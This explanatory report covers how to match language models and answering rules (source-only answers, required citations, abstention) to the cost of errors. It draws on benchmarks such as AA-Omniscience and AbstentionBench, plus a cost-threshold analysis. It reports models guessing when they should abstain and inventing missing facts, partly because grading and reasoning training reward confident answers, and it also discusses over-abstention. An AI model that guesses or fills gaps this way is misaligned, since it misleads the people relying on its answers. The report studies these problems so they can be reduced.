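# Matching language models and answering rules to task risk: source-only answers, required citations and abstention

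## What are these guardrails, and what is an unsupported answer?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write replies to prompts. Hospitals, law firms, companies and government departments use these models to answer questions from their staff and the public. Some of the answers are wrong but read as smoothly as the right ones. An organisation can address this by choosing a model that suits the task, since some models guess more readily than others, and by setting rules for how it answers, with stricter rules where a wrong answer would do more harm.

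Engineers call such a rule a guardrail. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for an algorithm that inspects a model's inputs and outputs and decides whether to intervene. A wider sense, more useful for question answering, covers any rule or check that limits what a model may answer or how, including a plain sentence in its instructions. The three rules that matter most for factual questions require the model to answer only from the documents supplied, to cite them, and to decline when they do not settle the question.

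### From the question to the answer

The simplest arrangement is closed-book answering, in which the model relies only on what it learned in training, stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools, illustrates the weakness of this approach with the years of court decisions. A model will probably give the right year for *Brown v. Board of Education* because the case is famous, but for an obscure case it may produce a year that only looks realistic.

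A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them into the prompt with the question, so the model can consult them when it answers.

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that Britain's Government Digital Service (2026) launched in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026, is a good example. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. According to the service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025, the team started with more than 700,000 pages, filtered out the kinds of document likely to contain personal data, and kept about 100,000. Software split those pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, then turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

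When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and looks for the passages closest to it. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes additional steps before and after this search. A model first sorts incoming messages, so that the system handles greetings and requests for advice differently from factual questions. After the search, a weighting scheme ranks current and relevant pages higher. The system then sends the question and the best passages to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which writes an answer. After a further check screens the answer, the user receives it with links to the pages it is based on.

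Every step after the search depends on what it retrieves. Lexis+ AI, one of the legal tools in the study by Magesh and colleagues, was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name, William Luther, resembled the name in the request.

A model given passages to answer from can still draw on its training, and it can blend the two, sometimes within one sentence. As Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, their survey of 134 papers, RAG also does not produce citations by itself. A developer has to add them. The answering rules govern how the model uses the passages that RAG supplies.

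### The three rules

Source-only answering requires every claim to come from the supplied documents. The rule is meant to keep the model from relying on its memory (what it retains from training), which may be out of date or wrong.

Under a citation requirement, the model must name the source or passage that supports each claim, so that readers can check it.

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because evidence or knowledge is insufficient. A rule that calls for it targets guessing.

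An instruction containing all three can be very short:

> Answer using only the passages below. After each claim, give the number of the passage that supports it. If the passages do not settle the question, write "The documents do not answer this" and stop.

Prompts in real systems are much the same. The one in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* (2024) limits the model to the sources, requires numbered references and supplies a set sentence for questions the sources cannot answer. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Reduce hallucinations*, treats these as three separate techniques. It also offers a stricter form of citation, in which the model reviews its draft, looks for a direct quotation to support each claim, and deletes any claim for which it finds none.

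Small differences in a prompt's wording change which rules apply. One prompt in *ExpertQA* (2023), a research collection of questions from specialists, tells the model to cite a source for every statement and to say "I don't know" when the context falls short. It also tells the model to use the documents but doesn't forbid it from drawing on memory, so it combines required citations with abstention but leaves out source-only answering. Any such instruction is only a request. GOV.UK Chat's developers ask the model to ignore its training data, but a model can't simply switch that data off.

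Citations vary in how precisely they locate the supporting text. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs and 12% cited single sentences. A link to a forty-page policy satisfies a loosely worded citation requirement, but the reader still has to do nearly all of the checking.

Abstention also comes in degrees. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats a flat "I don't know" as full abstention and a refusal followed by a tentative guess as partial. GOV.UK Chat deliberately gives partial answers when official guidance covers only part of a question. These differ from hedged guesses because the part it answers may be well supported. Anyone measuring a system has to decide beforehand how to count such replies.

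### True, supported and cited

An answer can be true, it can have support in the supplied documents, and it can carry a citation. These are separate properties.

A claim is supported if a given document backs it up, whether or not the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test for this. A source passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age at the time, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes. The test therefore allows simple inferences and doesn't require a claim to match the source's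 wording.

The test deliberately does not check whether P is correct. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that an answer can therefore be grounded in its source and still be wrong. If a hospital leaflet prints the wrong dose, an assistant that repeats it gives a supported but false answer.

An answer can also be true but unsupported. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list the actresses but not their roles, so a model that names the right role didn't get it from the passages. The strong models of 2024 were right on 35–62% of questions whose passages lacked the necessary information. Joren and colleagues believe most of these correct answers come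 from memory and some from luck, since guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. An answer that rests on memory or luck breaks the source-only rule even when it is correct.

An answer can include a citation and still be unsupported. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) gives an example about sesame milk, in which the model wrote that one grinds the seeds to a fine powder and mixes them with water or other liquids, and cited "Passage 2" for the claim. The annotator noted that this "might be correct", but that the passages do not directly give the method. A reader who doesn't open Passage 2 will assume the claim is well documented.

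Magesh and colleagues give a legal example, in which a response correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call such a response misgrounded and say that errors of this kind may be more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot. If another supplied document establishes the right, the answer is supported and only the citation is wrong. A careful check therefore covers both whether the cited passage supports the claim and whether anything in the supplied material does.

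An unsupported answer is one that the permitted evidence does not back, whether or not it is true. Researchers define the more familiar word, hallucination, in different ways. Suppose a model's documents do not settle a question, and the model answers it correctly from memory without a citation. Magesh and colleagues would code the answer as incomplete, because they define a hallucination as a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. Joren and colleagues compare answers with a known correct answer, so they would mark it correct. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, would call it a hallucination, because their five-part definition includes answering when the documents are insufficient. Their definition also includes refusing to answer when the documents are sufficient, which few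 people would call a hallucination.

The choice of definition can dominate the result of a measurement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria, both of which use the short reference answer that comes with a test question. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. An answer that gets the main point right and adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second.

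Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. Of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, the person accepted 147. GPT-5.4, given a faithfulness-style prompt, flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinations. When the prompt spelled out factual correctness, false alarms fell to 40, but GPT-5.4 missed 17 real errors, up from none. Faithfulness is still often the right thing to measure in RAG, and Valjakka and colleagues do not conclude otherwise, but a "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which criterion produced it.

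### Four outcomes and four rates

Whether a system should have answered a question depends on whether the question was answerable from its documents. Joren and colleagues call the supplied passages sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient with the added information that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer. Song and colleagues' definition does, because it counts a question as answerable if the documents back at least one claim in a known correct answer. If the only relevant document contains a mistake, Joren and colleagues would count the question as answerable, but Song and colleagues would not.

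The tester must also choose which documents to judge responses against. Song and colleagues use the passages the search returned, which isolates the model's performance. An organisation testing a whole system has reason to use the full collection, since the user is left without an answer whether the search or the model failed.

With that settled, every question is either answerable or not, and the system either answers it or withholds an answer. That makes four outcomes, from which four rates follow:

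- Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers.
- The unsupported share is the proportion of the answers given that lack support.
- Missed abstention is the share of unanswerable questions that the system answers anyway.
- Over-abstention is the share of answerable questions on which it withholds an answer.

Take an invented medicines assistant in a hospital. Staff put 100 questions to it, of which 80 are answerable from its documents.

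| | Answered | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 76 (72 with support, 4 without) | 4 | 80 |
| Not answerable | 6 (none with support) | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Coverage is 82 out of 100, or 82%. The 4 unsupported answers in the top row plus all 6 answers in the second make the unsupported share 10 out of 82, or about 12%. Over-abstention is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Missed abstention is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

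Some of those 10 unsupported answers may be true, since the table records only whether the documents support them. Better abstention would not fix four of the 10, because the documents do answer those questions. The assistant was right to reply to them, but it did not stick to what the documents say.

The choice of denominator matters greatly. Wen and colleagues collect formulas from the literature, including a measure of failure to abstain that also counts bad answers to answerable questions. If "bad" means unsupported, the hospital assistant scores 10 out of 24, or 42%, on that measure, compared with 30% for missed abstention.

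The unsupported share also depends on the mix of questions, even if the assistant does not change. Suppose the staff ask 200 questions and half are unanswerable. At the same rates as before, the assistant answers 95 of the 100 answerable questions, 5 of them without support, and 30 of the 100 unanswerable ones. Over-abstention is still 5% and missed abstention still 30%, but the unsupported share is now 35 out of 125, or 28%. A figure measured on mostly answerable test questions can therefore be far too low for a system whose users ask about things its documents do not cover.

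## How do models differ in their readiness to guess?

When models have no documents to consult and can't answer a question, some nearly always decline, while others usually guess. Greater factual knowledge doesn't reliably make a model guess less, so an organisation choosing a model has to assess its knowledge and its readiness to guess separately. A model profile records how often the model is right, is wrong and declines.

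### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measures closed-book guessing with a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) called AA-Omniscience. For the first version, an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each is meant to have one short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert would know.

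The agent also revised or discarded its own draft questions. One was about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer depends on a particular web page rather than on Python itself.

The model under test gets no documents or tools. Its instructions ask it to say so if it doesn't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results therefore show how much a model guesses after being plainly asked not to.

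A second model then grades each reply. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place in million Btu per short ton, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted, as does a hedged guess. One sample reply says the model doesn't know who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but suggests two names, one of them right. That reply earns neither credit nor a penalty.

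Three figures come out of these grades. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for not attempted:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and abstaining counts as zero. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so it estimates how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. "Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, since there are no documents for an answer to be faithful to.

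In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Reading the current scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page that Artificial Analysis updates continuously. At its highest setting, the model has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of wrong answers, about 12 in 100. Of every 100 questions, the model therefore failed to get 21 right and gave wrong answers to about 12 of those, a hallucination rate of about 57%. This rate is calculated from rounded scores, and rounding alone could put it anywhere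 from 51% to 63%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates on the page, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%.

A rate of 4% means that a model gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, however many it answers correctly. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the top three net scores, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and the Gemini models give so few wrong answers that their accuracy can be no more than about 66%. Out of 100 hard questions, Fable 5.2 therefore answers at least 13 more correctly than either Gemini model and roughly 8 to 11 more incorrectly. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

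We can learn very little about LFM3-1.7B from its rate alone. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%, and a model with a rate of 8% may give hardly any right answers. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among models whose parameters are public, and LFM3-1.7B is tiny. On the original version of the test, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed at one point was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model.

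Results from November 2025 show how misleading the rate can be. The table gives them for four models, per 100 questions. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
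| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But it could answer so few correctly that its definite answers were wrong at least as often as GPT-5's. The last column shows how often a model's definite answers are wrong, which is what matters to someone reading an answer. For Fable 5.2 on the newer and harder version, that figure is about 12 out of 91, or 13%, even though its hallucination rate is 57%, compared with Haiku's 26%.

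The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%, although it makes no more mistakes than before. Accuracy and the number of wrong answers per 100 questions are safer figures to compare.

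### Settings, updates and subjects

Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. Its effect on guessing varies by model. Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 79% between its third-highest and highest settings, and its net score rises from 64 to 67. The implied number of wrong answers stays at 12 or 13 per 100, so the extra effort adds a few right answers and hardly affects guessing. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published when the model came out, gives a rate of 11% at high effort. A deployer who runs Carbon at high effort therefore can't rely on its medium-effort rate.

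Updates can also change a model's readiness to guess. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose much less than the hallucination rate, from about 22.0 to 23.8 per 100 questions. Right answers also rose by 1.8 per 100, so the net score stayed level.

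A new model can score higher overall than its predecessor and still be more inclined to guess. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but that its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%. An organisation that had chosen Opus 4.8 for its caution would have lost some of that caution by upgrading.

A profile sometimes reflects more than one model. By default, when safety filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic passes it to an older Claude model. Older models produced about 4% of the output in Artificial Analysis' full suite of tests on Fable 5.1. The published scores for Fable 5.2 also come from tests with the default fallback on. A deployer that configures the model differently may see slightly different behaviour.

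Model rankings also vary by subject. In the first round of results, Jackson and colleagues found no model that led in all six fields. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A law firm and a hospital could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same table. The free sample of questions is too small to give them reliable results for a single field. The questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources.

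### Why grading encourages guessing

Most tests of language models count only right answers. Artificial Analysis' benchmark announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that this gives models, and the laboratories training them, a reason to attempt every question. Similarly, a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers has nothing to lose by guessing. Jackson and colleagues trace the argument to a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

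A model that can answer only 60 of 100 questions without guessing must either abstain or guess on the other 40. If one guess in ten is right, guessing on all 40 adds 4 right answers and 36 wrong ones.

| Method of grading | Abstains on 40 | Guesses on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 60 | 64 |
| Net score | 60 | 28 |
| AA-Omniscience's share of the Intelligence Index (maximum 15) | 11 | 6.4 |

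The model that guesses ranks higher when only right answers are counted, although nine out of ten of its guesses are false. It ranks lower on the net score and on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, which gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect to earn *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) by answering, which is more than 0 only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues also consider a penalty of half a point, which would lower the threshold to one in three.

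No single penalty for wrong answers suits everyone. Under the net score, a model should answer a question about a drug dose even if it is only 51% sure, which few hospitals would accept. A model that never answered would score 0, enough for fourth place out of 36 models in November 2025, when only three scored above zero. The most cautious of the 36 still attempted 42% of the questions.

If grading shapes what developers build, tests that penalise wrong answers should change the models. There are signs of this, though they don't prove the cause. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. Less than a year later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of its gain on the Intelligence Index to lower hallucination. The questions had changed by then, but that alone is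 unlikely to explain such a large difference. A developer's earlier models are therefore a poor guide to how much its next one will guess.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Training for reasoning may be a second cause of guessing. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers often train such models on mathematics and coding problems whose solutions a program can check. These problems all have answers, so the model gets little practice at noticing when a question has no answer.

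Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect with *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

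The right response to these questions is to abstain, whatever the model knows, whereas every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that the model may or may not know. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so a recall of 70% means missed abstention of 30%. They define abstention broadly, counting caveats and partial answers as well as a plain "I don't know". A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

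In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, abstention varied enormously with the type of question. The models declined nearly all questions about things nobody knows, but almost none in MediQ, a medical set in which the case description lacks necessary details. Size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well. More accurate models did not reliably abstain better either. They did on incomplete mathematics problems, but they abstained less on questions about recent events.

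To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% worse on average after the reasoning training, and it fell even in mathematics and science, which the training covered. For s1.1, accuracy on answerable problems rose as abstention fell. When a problem lacked necessary information, the models often invented it and then solved the problem.

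Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention. When the researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at various limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), higher limits improved accuracy, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, so a user who sees only the answer would not know about them.

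A model can get worse at abstaining in one stage of training after improving in earlier ones. Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The first stage, in which the model imitates good replies, and the second, in which it learns from people's preferences between replies, improved abstention on most types of question. The third stage, which rewards the model for correct answers that a program can verify, made abstention worse. This fits the arithmetic above, since the model loses nothing by guessing if a wrong answer and an abstention both earn no reward.

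The reward for correct answers can't be the only cause. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were trained without it, by imitating reasoning that other models had written, and they also abstained less. The examples they imitated may matter as much as the reward, if nearly all of them end in a definite solution.

AbstentionBench covers an early generation of reasoning models, and its comparison uses two of them. In the 2026 AA-Omniscience results, Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% with its reasoning set to high, which shows that a model can reason heavily and still abstain often. These results don't show that newer models would also notice when a question leaves out a fact they need, such as a dog's weight, because AA-Omniscience contains no unanswerable questions.

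### Training a model to abstain

The Tülu results suggest that training can improve abstention or weaken it, and show that improvement on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The first two stages improved abstention overall, but the first sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions, and they propose adding more. They also suggest including uncertain cases in the training for reasoning.

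Developers can also change the reward, either by deducting points for wrong answers or by giving partial credit for abstaining. With either change, the model scores higher by abstaining when its chance of being right falls below some threshold. Both changes can also make the model abstain too often. For example, if abstaining earns a third of a point and a model starts out right on only a fifth of the hard questions, it earns more by declining them all than by attempting them. It may then stop trying questions it could have learned to answer.

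Tests of such training therefore need answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. A model that has simply learned to refuse will miss fewer abstentions, but it will also decline more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this by measuring precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models they tested erred mostly by answering when they should have abstained. They also increased abstention without training by adding an instruction that described when to decline, but they doubt that such an instruction improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty.

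### Profiles without documents and behaviour with them

A model in a closed-book test has to judge whether it knows the answer, but under a source-only rule it has to judge whether the supplied documents answer the question, even if it already knows the answer. AA-Omniscience gives full credit for a correct answer from memory, which a source-only rule forbids. The wide knowledge that puts Fable 5.2 at the top of the table could help it interpret a difficult document or lead it to fill a gap it should have reported, and its closed-book score doesn't show which effect to expect.

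Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search tools, because a model that recognises what it doesn't know can look it up. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the AbstentionBench results give some reason for doubt. Models that nearly always abstained on questions nobody can answer did badly on some questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. A system whose search returns incomplete passages is in a situation much more like the second.

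Rankings also change when a test supplies documents. The software company Vectara tests how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a text. According to a comparison on CodingFleet's company blog, which is weak evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience among the models covered. On Vectara's test, however, it added unsupported claims in 12.0% of cases, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

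Artificial Analysis uses a separate test for work with documents, Harvey LAB-AA, which it developed with the legal software company Harvey. In its 120 tasks, a model reads case files and writes memos, summaries and other legal documents. One grading model then lists every statement that contradicts the files, attributes to them something they don't contain, or makes a specific claim about the case with no basis in them. A second grading model checks the list and removes any statement that was wrongly included. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

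That is close to a measure of unsupported answers, and it is more relevant to a source-only system than any closed-book score. It does not measure whether the model cites case law correctly. A model may abandon a task as impossible, but abstaining scores zero, the same as making something up.

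## How does the cost of an error decide the model and the rules?

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for every wrong answer, whether the question is about a drug dose or a philosopher's thought experiment. An organisation can replace that one-point penalty with its own estimate of the harm a wrong answer would do. This estimate determines how sure a model should be before it answers, and it often changes which model scores highest.

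### The answering threshold

The theory of when to abstain is decades older than language models. A pattern-recognition program, such as one that reads printed characters, can reject an unclear case instead of classifying it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for deciding when to reject. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates that the program should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. The rule assumes that the true probabilities are known.

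The earlier calculation of when a guess pays treated abstention as free. Now suppose an abstention costs *c*, while a right answer is still worth 1 and a wrong one costs *L*. Abstaining is then worth −*c* instead of 0, and a model whose chance of being right is *q* should answer when

*q* > (*L* − *c*) / (1 + *L*)

If abstaining carries no penalty, an *L* of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, an *L* of 3 gives 75% and an *L* of 9 gives 90%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same conversion and stress that the right penalty for an error depends on the context. In their example, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit.

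Someone who finds it hard to judge how bad an error would be can start from the threshold instead. When abstaining carries no penalty, *L* equals *q*/(1 − *q*) at the threshold, so a manager who wants answers only when they are at least 95% likely to be right is treating a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good.

### Comparing two models

Take two models and 100 questions. Model A gets 79 right and 12 wrong and withholds 9, which are roughly Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience, with partly correct answers counted as withheld. Model B is invented and more cautious, with 60 right, 2 wrong and 38 withheld. If abstaining is free, they score as follows:

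| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 54 |
| 9 | −29 | 42 |

Model A is the better choice for a quiz, but when the penalty for an error is 9, its score is negative, which means the organisation would do better with no system. A's score turns negative once *L* passes about 6.6, while B's stays positive until *L* reaches 30.

The two models tie when 79 − 12*L* − 9*c* equals 60 − 2*L* − 38*c*, which simplifies to *L* = 1.9 + 2.9*c*. B is better when *L* is higher than that, and A is better when it is lower.

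The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail. Turning a wrong answer into an abstention gains *L* − *c*, and turning a right answer into an abstention loses 1 + *c*. If there is no penalty for abstaining and *L* is 9, a guardrail is worthwhile as long as it withholds fewer than nine right answers for each wrong one it prevents. If *L* is 1, it must withhold fewer than one. A guardrail that suits a hospital can therefore do more harm than good in a marketing department, even if it works equally well in both.

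### When silence is costly

Abstaining usually has a downside. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an injured person who needs to know how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should say "I don't know", but a friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer.

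Raising *c* lowers the threshold. With an *L* of 9 and a *c* of 3, a model should answer whenever it is more than 60% likely to be right, compared with 90% when abstaining carries no penalty. Model A, which guesses more, then does better than model B, scoring −56 against −72. Both beat a system that never answers, which would score −300. If the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold falls to zero and the model should always answer.

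In an emergency, a ship's officer treating a casualty out of radio contact has to act, so an answer that is probably right is better than none. But most organisations can reduce *c*, the harm done by a refusal. A refusal that connects the user to a nurse within a minute does far less harm than one that leaves the user without help, which makes a strict threshold for answering practical.

### The risk-coverage curve

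A developer can change a model's profile in the comparison above by withholding the answers in which the model has least confidence. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the options as a curve that shows how much coverage, the share of cases the system accepts, a developer must give up for each reduction in risk. Risk is the average loss on the accepted cases, which is the share of answers that are wrong if every error counts the same.

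To draw the curve, a developer needs held-out questions, which are questions with known answers that nobody used to build or adjust the system. The system answers all of them and attaches a confidence score to each answer. The developer then tries different cutoffs and counts what remains. Here is an invented example with 100 questions and free abstention:

| Minimum confidence | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 | Score at *L* = 9 |
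|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 24 | 24% | 52 | 4 | −140 |
| 0.60 | 72 | 13 | 15% | 59 | 33 | −45 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 5 | 8% | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 1 | 2.5% | 38 | 36 | 30 |

The best cutoff is 0.60 when the penalty for an error (*L*) is 1, 0.80 when it is 3 and 0.95 when it is 9. The accuracy threshold applies to the least certain answers that the system lets through, and an average over all its answers can hide their lower accuracy. For an *L* of 9, the threshold is 90%. With a cutoff of 0.80, the answers are right 92% of the time overall, but the 25 with confidence between 0.80 and 0.95 are right only 84% of the time, so their errors lose more than their correct answers gain.

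Franc and colleagues point out that it is hard to set a cost for errors when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes of staff time. An organisation that would rather not set one can instead cap the share of wrong answers and maximise coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases below some level of expected loss and rejects those above it. With a 5% cap on wrong answers, an organisation would choose the 0.95 cutoff in the table, which still implies a cost for errors relative to abstentions.

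Small samples make the curve unreliable at its cautious end. One error in 40 answers is compatible with a true error rate of about 11%. Choosing the best of several cutoffs also makes the result look better than it is, so the developer should check the chosen cutoff on new questions. Zong and colleagues describe ways of choosing a cutoff that guarantee, with a stated probability, that the share of wrong answers stays under a limit.

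### Telling a model the stakes

It would be simpler to state the cost of an error in the prompt and let the model adjust. Zong and colleagues tested a method close to this, called I-CALM. Its prompt sets a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also includes a request for the model's confidence and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the model gives its best guess so the researchers can see what it withheld.

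I-CALM was tested on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Asked plainly, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. I-CALM therefore made the model more selective, but discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better for this model, with 32% wrong when the same share of questions was answered. I-CALM did better than that method on Llama 3 8B and about the same on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

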